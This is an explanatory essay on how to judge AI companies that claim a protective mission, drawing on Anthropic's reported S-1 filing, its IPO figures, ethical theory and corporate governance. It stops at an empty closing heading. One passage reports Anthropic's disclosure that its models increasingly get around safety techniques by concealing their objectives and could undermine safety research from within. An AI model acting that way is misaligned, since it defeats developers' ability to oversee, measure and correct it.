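# How to judge AI companies that say they exist to protect humanity

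## Companies that warn of the danger they are building

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most valuable artificial intelligence companies in the world, and both say they exist for a public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants to ensure that AI more capable than people "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies also sell products, pay their staff partly in shares and raise money from investors who expect a return. Observers disagree about whether to judge them by their purpose, their commercial results or some other standard.

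A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and part of the document lists what could go wrong for buyers. Most companies list competition, regulation and the economy. Anthropic listed those too, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that it also warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic filed the S-1 on 26 October 2026, and less than four weeks later investors bought its shares in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record.

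Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The basic offering of 980 million shares raised about $81 billion, more than the $75 billion that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX had raised in June (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares. In its closing notice, Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing stockholders who sold shares. Seven business partners, including the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic's rival Google, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price.

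Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a price of $119.68. A day later, the shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). If the number of shares had not changed since the first day, the company was then worth about $2.2 trillion.

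### How seriously to take the warning

One explanation for these warnings is that they are a formality. US law requires a company to disclose the material risks of an investment, and lawyers prefer to list too many because investors can sue over risks the company left out. Risks take up about 94 of the some 300 pages in Anthropic's disclosure, and much of that text is boilerplate.

The passages on AI itself are harder to dismiss, because they describe particular weaknesses that a lawyer would not have copied from another company's filing. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could undermine that work from inside. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some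 safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Amodei had also warned publicly of such dangers for years before he had shares to sell on a stock exchange.

Critics have mostly complained that the warning was too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic wrote at length about losses to investors but little about losses to everyone else. This is partly a complaint about the form itself, since an S-1 is meant to inform people who might buy the stock.

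Anthropic answers the puzzle with a condition. It wrote in its amended prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On this view, the danger depends on who builds the technology and how, so a careful builder would be part of the remedy. The argument then depends heavily on whether the builder is careful and who gets to check.

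### Frontier developers and existential risk

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, which few companies can afford to do. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. Sums of this size come from investors, lenders and customers. No charity has ever had that much to spend, so money comes up early in the history of both companies.

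Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Anthropic's filing describes several routes to serious harm. People could misuse a model to attack computer systems or, worse, to cause harm through biology. A highly autonomous system could act against its makers' wishes, at scale and without any human stepping in. AI could also concentrate wealth and power, or help an authoritarian government watch its whole population. Many of these harms, such as phishing and malware, fall far short of extinction, and experts disagree most about whether they could lead to it. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the figure.

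If the risk is real, even if it is much smaller than Amodei thinks, an ordinary company has poor incentives for handling it. Its owners collect the gains from a powerful new model and can lose no more than they invested, while the worst losses fall on people who never bought the product or the stock. Insurance often makes a business pay in advance for the dangers it creates, but Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry together, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Competition makes the incentives worse, since a company that pauses to run more tests may only lose customers to one that does not. NPR reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the present situation a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

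OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2015 founding announcement that the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They expected someone to build human-level AI eventually, and they wanted whoever did to be guided by a purpose other than profit.

### Four legal terms

Both companies have tried to write their purpose into their legal form. A *stockholder* owns part of a company, shares in its value and can usually vote for its directors. A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act in the interest of others, such as a company's stockholders or the people a charity serves. A *nonprofit* may earn money but has no owners and must spend the money on its stated purpose. A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public benefit against stockholders' financial interests.

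The 2022 sale of Twitter to Musk helps show what a public benefit corporation (PBC) is for. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave this example to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could also have considered the public's interest, though the law does not specify how much weight to give it.

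### OpenAI

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Backers pledged $1 billion, but the charity had received only $133 million by 2021. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the arm a very large business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the arm into a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. Musk had sued over the move away from charity, but he lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. On 8 June 2026 the company disclosed that it had filed a confidential draft S-1, the registration document for a public share offering, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork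 for IPO*). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time. It now plans to list in 2027.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei, one of seven co-founders, promised a clearer focus on safety, according to WTOP's *Anthropic hits a 380B valuation as it heightens competition with OpenAI* (2026). The founders made the company a PBC rather than putting it under a charity's control. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect some of the directors. Anthropic released the first version of Claude in 2023 and designed its products mainly for work, especially writing software. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June, a week before OpenAI announced its own, and went public about a year before OpenAI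 now plans to.

The two mission statements are similar. OpenAI's describes an outcome, that everyone should benefit, and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI that surpasses people at many tasks. Anthropic's covers how the work is done as well as the outcome, and applies to "advanced AI" of any kind. Anthropic has reworded its mission once since 2021, as Willison (2026) noted from its incorporation papers. Elsewhere in its filings, the company describes itself more plainly as striving to "help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI. Neither mission includes a date, a quantity or a test that the company could fail, so outsiders must decide what success would look like before they can judge whether either company is succeeding.

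Other frontier developers have more conventional corporate structures. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with stockholders. xAI, which Musk founded, now belongs to SpaceX, which has been publicly listed since June 2026. Their leaders also speak of benefits to humanity, so the same tests ought to apply to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in writing a public purpose into their legal structure.

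### Three questions

Commercial results are the easiest to find, though even they need some interpretation. Ortutay calls Anthropic unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, and because a reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as the stock rose. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini relays, and had hardly changed in two months. These figures are useful to an investor, but they don't show whether either company has made the arrival of powerful AI any safer. Judging that requires looking at what the founders meant to do, how the company behaves, and what has changed in the world because it exists.

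Profit can support a company's mission or work against it. Amodei describes Anthropic's path as a "middle way" between refusing to build the technology and building it recklessly, in which commercial success shows that a careful company can make money. On the day of the listing, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that the new money only strengthened its resolve. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurts the business, the stock price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. A fall in the price would also affect its staff, since each co-founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal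 motive but doesn't remove it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A company's claim to be protecting humanity could be a reason to examine it more closely or less. A company that names the danger and accepts a legal duty to weigh the public interest has done something a silent competitor has not, which might seem to earn it some trust, but it has also told everyone how much is at stake if its judgement is wrong. Kreps worries about that judgement even when the people are sincere. She told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" really do think their work is for the good of humanity, and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Google, too, expressed good intentions in a prospectus, giving its motto "Don't Be Evil" a prominent place in the one it issued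 in 2004. The motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

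## Purpose, motive, conduct and results as things to judge

People who say that Google abandoned "Don't Be Evil" could mean that its managers stopped caring about the motto, that they never gave it any weight when making decisions, that the company acted wrongly, or that the world is worse off because of the company. Each charge needs different evidence, and a company could be guilty of only one. Calls to judge OpenAI or Anthropic by its mission are ambiguous in the same way. They could refer to the stated purpose, the motives of the people in charge, the rules those people use to make decisions, the company's conduct, or the results.

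### Five objects of judgement

The *stated purpose* is the outcome or task a company publicly commits to. Evidence of it is easy to find in charters, filings and announcements. A reader can ask whether the purpose is worth pursuing, whether it is clear enough that the company could fail at it, and whether the wording has changed. None of this shows that anyone at the company acts on the purpose.

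*Motives* are the reasons why the people who control the company act as they do. They differ from intentions. Two founders may both intend to make AI safe, one because he fears for his children and the other because he wants to be admired. Private messages and testimony under oath help to reveal motives much more than public statements do, because a cynic would make the same public statements. The best evidence comes from occasions when the mission conflicted with making money, though even then people often have mixed motives and may not know which one decided their choice.

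*Decision rules* are the procedures, written or customary, that settle who decides, what they must find out first and what they must consider. Examples include the power to dismiss a chief executive and a ban on releasing any model that fails a certain test. Company documents show the formal rules, and records of votes and disputes show whether anyone follows them. A veto that nobody has ever used may be an effective deterrent, or it may have no effect.

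*Conduct* is what the company does and fails to do, including the models it releases, the tests it skips and the laws it lobbies against. Outsiders can compare a promise made on a known date with what the company did later, although much of its conduct is private.

*Results* are the differences between the world as it is and as it would have been without the company. For a safety mission, the most important result is a change in the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that change directly, so results are the hardest of the five to establish.

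### Whether a company can have motives

Journalists write that OpenAI "wants" something or that Anthropic "fears" something, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is more than a figure of speech. Peter French held that a corporation can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure, which combines many people's intentions and acts into a company decision. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends a more detailed version of this view. He says an agent needs beliefs about the world, goals for it, and the ability to act on those goals in light of those beliefs. Even a thermostat has all three in a very basic form. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and follow them, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. List sees no reason why a company could not meet these conditions, but whether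 a particular company does depends on how its founders and directors have organised it.

Much of the appeal of this view comes from cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. If the company itself was an agent, it could be blamed. List adds that wanting a culprit does not prove there is one, since some disasters may be nobody's fault.

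*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) uses a voting puzzle to give a better reason to take groups seriously. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though every point has a two-to-one majority. A direct vote would reject the sacrifice unanimously, but if the group votes on each point and follows the logic, it will make the sacrifice anyway. The same people with the same motives reach opposite decisions under different voting rules. A board deciding whether to delay a model could face the same problem, so its members' good motives do not guarantee that it will make the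 decision they think best.

Critics doubt that any of this gives a company a mind. Anthony Quinton, whom List answers, thought that talk of a group's beliefs was a metaphor for the beliefs of its members. Others object that a company has no mind to form an intention and no body to carry it out. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that, in business ethics and corporate crime, people who want to hold companies responsible too often rely on "attenuated fictions, poor analogies, and obvious instrumentalism". *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* blames the weakness of the social responsibility movement on the mistake of treating companies as moral agents, and argues that the movement's aims would fare better as political aims.

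Pettit's puzzle doesn't refute the critics, who can accept that a group's decision may differ from what its members prefer and still deny that the group has a motive. Judging an AI company doesn't require settling this. Anyone who doubts that companies have motives can examine the motives of the people involved, including those who carry out the company's decisions, the directors and owners who authorise them, and the founders who designed the organisation. Those who think companies do have motives will have to look for them largely in the decision rules. Morrison and Mota, for instance, describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives what an organisation does, so a mission statement that never affects a decision would not be part of it.

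### Four imagined developers

Suppose four frontier developers all promise to bring humanity safely through the arrival of powerful AI. The leaders of Alder and Birch are sincere, meaning they would give up money for the mission. The leaders of Cedar and Dogwood are cynical and value the mission only for the staff and customers it attracts.

Alder invents safety methods that its rivals copy, which makes a catastrophe less likely than if Alder had never existed. Birch works just as hard on safety, but its releases provoke rivals into rushing, so the risk grows. Cedar does excellent safety work because banks and hospitals pay well for reliable models, and the risk falls. Dogwood skips tests whenever they would delay a sale, which increases the risk.

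Ethicists from three traditions reach different verdicts. Consequentialists judge an act by its effects, Kantians by whether it respects duties to other people, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses.

| Developer | Consequentialist | Kantian | Virtue ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: sincere, lowers risk | Good | Good, if it wronged nobody on the way | Good, if its leaders were also wise |
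| Birch: sincere, raises risk | Bad, though perhaps a reasonable mistake | Possibly good, if it wronged nobody | Depends on whether its leaders were careless or unlucky |
| Cedar: cynical, lowers risk | Good | Some right acts, but without moral worth | Useful work by people of poor character |
| Dogwood: cynical, raises risk | Bad | Bad | Bad |

They differ most sharply over Cedar. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued that motives affect how highly we should think of a person but not whether the act was right. Someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward. The same reasoning applies to Cedar, which provides reliability because banks pay for it. Motives still matter in practice to a consequentialist because they help predict what a company will do next. Cedar will probably stop providing reliability if the banks stop paying.

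In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that an act can conform to the moral law and still lack moral worth. The philosopher Velleman explains this with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because honesty attracts customers. The other would like to cheat and refrains only because cheating is wrong. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth. Cedar's safety work resembles the first shopkeeper's honesty. Kantians would also object to Cedar's conduct, since its leaders recruit people by professing a purpose they don't hold.

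Birch is harder for a Kantian to judge, because a good will takes more than sincerity. Velleman describes Kant's good will as "a will that does right", as opposed to one that does good. In a passage that Nagel quotes in *Moral Luck*, Kant distinguishes a good will from a mere wish and says it requires "the summoning of all the means in our power". Birch's leaders would therefore have to do what they could to find out whether they were speeding up the race. A virtue ethicist would ask much the same of them. People who want to save the world but avoid any evidence that they are endangering it have a serious fault of character, while people who looked carefully and got it wrong may not.

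Consequentialists disagree about Birch. Those who judge by actual effects will say it acted wrongly. Those who judge by the effects its leaders could reasonably have expected may say it made the right decisions but they turned out badly.

Some of the disagreement disappears once people say what they are judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) separates judgements of character, acts, states of affairs and responsibility. A person can consistently think that Cedar's leaders are frauds and that they have made the world safer. But if only one of Cedar and Birch could stay in business, a consequentialist would normally choose Cedar. A Kantian might first want to know whether either company had lied, broken promises or endangered people without their consent, which can't be determined from the descriptions of their motives and results.

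### A reckless gamble that pays off

A fifth developer, Elm, is about to train a model far more capable than any before it. Its engineers think there is a one in ten chance of losing control of the model, and they ask for three months to add safeguards. Elm's leaders refuse because a rival is close behind. Nothing goes wrong, and the model later finds dangerous flaws in other companies' systems. Elm has then reduced the risk of catastrophe as much as Alder did.

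Most people would hesitate to praise Elm as they praise Alder. One reason is the principle that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on things they control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Control Principle. Elm's leaders controlled the decision but not whether the model would be safe. Another company that took the same risk and caused harm would deserve the same blame as Elm.

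Nagel pointed out that people do not judge each other this way. They blame a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement far more if he hits someone than if the pavement is empty. Nagel thought that blame for negligence seems to depend on the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. He did not regard this as a simple mistake. He also thought that political gambles, such as launching a revolution, could look right or wrong depending on how they ended, and that the people taking them could know this in advance.

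Bernard Williams, who coined the term "moral luck", went further. His example was a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in hardship to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify this choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that he counted only luck that belonged to the project itself. If the painter turned out to lack talent, he would have been wrong to go, but an injury that ended his career early would not show whether he had been right to go. By the same reasoning, if a power cut happened to stop the model before it did any harm, Elm could not claim that its success vindicated it.

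The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Williams's argument because whether the painter's decision was justified depends on what he had reason to believe when he made it. Later success may make the decision easier to defend, but it cannot change whether it was justified. This is the better view for judging AI developers. Even Nagel accepted that some acts are so risky "that no results can make them all right".

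Good outcomes are also weak evidence of good decisions when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of disaster each time it trains a new model and a reckless one has a 10% chance. The careful developer will avoid disaster 99% of the time and the reckless one 90% of the time, so a single safe outcome barely helps to tell them apart. But if the reckless developer trains ten models, its chance of avoiding disaster every time is only about 35%. If the disaster is human extinction, no one will be left to judge the decision that caused it.

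Outcomes still matter when judging how much someone is responsible for. In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman distinguishes this from how blameworthy they are. A murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer who misses is not, but the two may be equally blameworthy. Similarly, Elm's leaders helped to find the flaws and are not responsible for any disaster, but they are as blameworthy for the gamble as they would be if they had lost it.

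### What a good end can excuse

Suppose Alder reduced the risk partly by lying to a regulator about a failed test, because the truth would have delayed Alder and let Dogwood get ahead. Kant discussed a similar case in which a man borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he cannot. The lender does not know the real arrangement, so he cannot agree to it. The borrower treats him as a mere means, and for Kant no good use of the money would change that. Alder's leaders treat the regulator the same way.

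Another problem with a company's broken promises is that the people who made them may have left. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists the ability to make and honour commitments as one of the five. If a company has that ability, new leaders cannot discard an old promise to staff or donors just because they didn't make it.

Imposing risks is harder to rule out. Every driver exposes strangers to a small chance of death without asking them, and a ban on all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. People accept driving because the risk of any one trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers must follow rules and carry insurance. A developer that thinks its product might kill everyone has a much weaker case for imposing that risk, particularly when the people exposed to it have never agreed.

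Consequentialists can condemn Alder's lie too. Mill thought that even a convenient lie weakens people's trust in each other's word, on which much of social life depends. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but wanted people to acknowledge the exceptions and define their limits. An AI company with a safety mission has particular reason to follow this rule. If regulators catch Alder in one lie, they will discount its next warning, and much of Alder's value lies in being believed. Its leaders are also poor judges of when to make an exception, because a lie that helps the mission will often help the share price as well.

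This reply depends on the lie doing more harm than good in the long run. If a lie would certainly prevent extinction and nobody would ever find out, a consequentialist seems to have no reason to refuse to tell it. Kantians think this shows what is wrong with consequentialism. A consequentialist can answer that no real company is ever in that position, and that people who feel certain they are should distrust the feeling. Both sides can therefore support a rule that a company may not use its own forecasts to justify dishonesty. They would still disagree about whether Alder wronged the regulator if its lie really made everyone safer.

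### Who is judging, and why

An engineer deciding whether to join Birch needs to know what her work would add to the world and whether anyone will listen if she warns of a danger. The founders' motives are useful evidence about this, but founders can leave or change their minds, so the decision rules deserve at least as much attention. She should also consider her own share of the responsibility. List argues that people who knowingly and willingly support a group's decision may bear some of it even if none of them could have changed the outcome alone, like voters in a large majority.

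A hospital that buys Cedar's model mainly needs to know whether the model works and whether Cedar keeps its promises about patients' data, which are both questions about conduct. The leaders' cynicism matters to the hospital if it makes them likely to cheat when nobody is checking. A customer who worries about paying for a dangerous race also has to ask about results.

Regulators cannot observe motives directly, and they should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The law often waits for harm. US law generally punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, and it treats a careless person who injures someone differently from a careless person who injures no one. This may be tolerable for road accidents, where victims can sue afterwards, but it does not work for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue. It is better for regulators to look at decision rules and conduct, and to apply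 the same law to Alder and Dogwood. List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes fields should have to show, before they are licensed, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. He argues that such a rule would have prevented a ferry company that fell short from running a ferry at all.

A historian knows how things turned out and may also have the companies' files. If she finds the engineers' one-in-ten estimate in Elm's archive, she can conclude that the gamble helped the world but that Elm's leaders were wrong to take it. When she judges Birch, she has to guard against hindsight and ask what its leaders could have known about their rivals at the time.

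An investor who wants only a return cares about the mission as far as it affects the share price. The decision rules matter to him because they determine when directors may put the mission ahead of his money. He can judge the company by its commercial results more directly than anyone else can. Many investors would add that profit shows how much good a company does for other people, since customers pay only for what they value.

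## What profit shows about a company's value to society

In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman made a serious argument for the view that profit measures the good a company does for other people. Applying it to a real company requires choosing a measure of success from several *commercial outcomes*, which include revenue, profit, cash flow, market value and the wealth of owners and staff. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show how much these measures can differ.

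### Six measures of one company

Most of the figures in this table come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales to customers | $16.3 billion |
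| Operating result | Revenue minus the costs of running the business | Loss of $693 million |
| Operating margin | Operating result as a share of revenue | About −4% |
| Operating cash flow | Cash the business took in minus cash it paid out | $3.9 billion |
| Net result | Operating result after all other gains, losses, interest and tax | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Market value | What investors think the whole company is worth | $965 billion (in May) |

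A company can record an operating loss and still take in more cash than it spends, because some of its expenses aren't paid in cash. For example, Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and accounting rules treat those shares as an expense.

Anthropic's net loss was one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), but $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a startup $100 and may later swap the loan for ten shares. When a share is worth $10, the note is worth about $100. If the share rises to $30, the note is worth about $300. A company that carries the note at its current value then shows a debt of $300 and records the extra $200 as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything. Reuters' *Anthropic logged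 net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's charge reflected a higher estimate of its notes' value and was not a cash cost. When lenders take their shares, the debt disappears, and Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as "already de facto converted". Existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company, but most of the loss arose because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

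Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations by its staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, without the donation charges and pay in shares, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. This adjusted margin helps show whether customers cover the cost of serving them, but it overstates the company's profitability because pay in shares is a real cost to the other stockholders.

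Some of these items may benefit society while making the company's financial results look worse. The donation programme, which exists to give money to charity, made the quarter look worse. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts and discounts, which left more money with customers, had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million since the second quarter.

### Friedman's argument for profit

Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, was answering executives who said that business had a social conscience. His argument goes roughly like this:

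1. Only people have responsibilities, so the real issue is what a company's executives owe, and to whom.
2. Executives work for the owners and should do what the owners want. Usually that is to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.
3. If "social responsibility" means anything more than this, it means acting against the owners' interests, for example by cutting pollution further than the law requires or the business needs.
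4. Other people then pay for it. Stockholders earn less, customers pay more or staff take lower wages.
5. Taking people's money for a public purpose amounts to taxing them, and that is a job for governments, which voters and courts can control.
6. Executives aren't qualified for it anyway. Someone who runs a company well may know nothing about how to reduce inflation.

Friedman concluded that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while it "stays within the rules of the game". By this he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud.

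Friedman's argument counts less against a company like Anthropic than people often assume. He accepted that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose instead of profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells buyers about the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, so anyone who bought shares after reading it can hardly complain of a secret tax. Friedman's doubt about competence still applies, since building good models doesn't make someone an expert on what humanity needs.

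A more serious difficulty is that a business can affect people who never agreed to any of these transactions. Friedman defended markets on the grounds of unanimity. In an ideal market, nobody can coerce anyone else, and people who don't expect to benefit can stay out. If a sale affects only the buyer, the seller and the seller's staff and suppliers, profit is good evidence that the sale created value, because the customer paid no more than the product was worth to her, everyone who helped to make it accepted their pay, and the seller still had money left over. But people who live downwind of a factory never agreed to breathe its smoke. Economists call the smoke's effect on them an *externality*, meaning a harm or benefit of a business that falls on people outside its transactions.

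Friedman left pollution to the government and admitted that society could not avoid political decisions altogether. His conclusion therefore holds only if the rules of the game already make companies avoid harming others or pay for the harm. Where the rules don't, a company can legally raise its profit by harming other people.

He also argued that people who thought politics too slow had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. This is a good reply to a manager who spends stockholders' money on his favourite causes, but it is much weaker when the harm would fall on people in other countries, who have no vote, or when the technology changes faster than legislatures can pass laws.

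### Owners who want more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that managers should serve a company's owners, but argue that owners want more than money. Shareholders also buy electric cars and fair trade coffee, for example. Hart and Zingales suggest that a consumer who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage would want a company she partly owns to do the same.

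Friedman would have said that the company should earn the money and let the stockholder decide what to do with it. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is a donation, which she can make just as well herself. They disagree when the harm comes from the product or the way the company makes it. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity ammunition magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Stockholders who worry about shootings could spend their share of the profit on gun control, but not selling the magazines may be far more effective. The same is often true of frontier AI, because a stockholder who fears that a model is dangerous cannot use her share of the profit to undo its release.

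In their model, a company chooses between a clean action, which harms nobody, and a dirty one, which earns more but damages outsiders. Each stockholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0, if she cares only about money, and 1, if she counts a dollar of harm to strangers as heavily as a dollar of profit. She votes for the clean action when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage.

For example, the clean action might earn $100 while the dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage. Society then gains $100 from the clean action and only $90 from the dirty one. The stockholder votes for the clean action if her λ is more than 50/60, or five-sixths.

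She might sell to someone who will choose the dirty action anyway. A bidder who cares only about money can offer $120 for the clean company, planning to make it dirty and earn $150. The bidder can also threaten to force out anyone who refuses, paying them less. No small stockholder expects her own decision to change the outcome, so each sells, and the company turns dirty even if most of them would have voted against it. Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company for $150 and clean it up, since it would then earn only $100. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They say American takeover law now makes such a raid difficult, but the drift may continue because many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise stockholder value.

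Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let stockholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* points out that a vote would also ease Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because managers could no longer choose the social goal on their own. Some stockholders do seem to want more than money. Hart and Zingales's later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a dramatic increase in stockholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce a company's market value.

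For a frontier developer, votes are at best a partial remedy because they count only the preferences of owners, however much everyone else stands to lose. At Anthropic, one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so a vote would mainly reflect what the founders want. Hart and Zingales also leave open whether a company may do something harmful because a rival would otherwise do it, perhaps with worse effects, and that question matters a great deal in AI.

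### The case against trusting managers

Another possibility is to let managers look after everyone's interests at their own discretion. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, said companies should do this. The heads of 181 companies, together worth more than $13 trillion, promised to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as stockholders.

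In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) examined whether such promises mean much. They found that companies had not added the promise to their governance guidelines, which describe how a board should work. The full version of the article (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) adds that most of the chief executives signed the statement without asking their boards to approve it, before or afterwards. Chief executives who expected to run their companies differently would probably have asked.

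Many American states allow directors who are selling a company to consider the interests of employees and others. Bebchuk and Tallarita also studied sales in those states and found that corporate leaders had bargained for stockholders and for themselves but had made little use of their power to protect anyone else. They attribute this to incentives, since executives and directors have strong reasons to raise the value of the stock and few reasons to help others at stockholders' expense.

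The two authors believe that trusting managers would fail to help and would also do harm. Managers who answer to everyone can justify almost any decision, so they become harder to hold to account. The public may also stop pressing for laws that would really protect it. The authors would prefer such laws, including labour protections, consumer rules and carbon taxes.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence comes from conventional companies, whose leaders were allowed but not required to consider other people's interests. Anthropic's founders set out with a mission, accepted a legal duty to weigh it and kept enough votes to resist some pressure from stockholders, which might make them behave better than the managers in the study. But managers who are protected from their stockholders can serve themselves as well as the public, and Bebchuk and Tallarita suspect that this freedom is part of what attracts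 managers to the idea of considering other people's interests. Tallarita's warning that investors will press Anthropic when safety hurts the business fits the same analysis.

Friedman would have agreed with the Harvard authors that the law, rather than managers, should decide how to protect the public, though they differ a good deal over how much protection is needed. So profit is a reliable guide to an AI developer's value to society only if the law can make the developer pay for the harm it might cause.

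### A profitable product that costs society $70 billion

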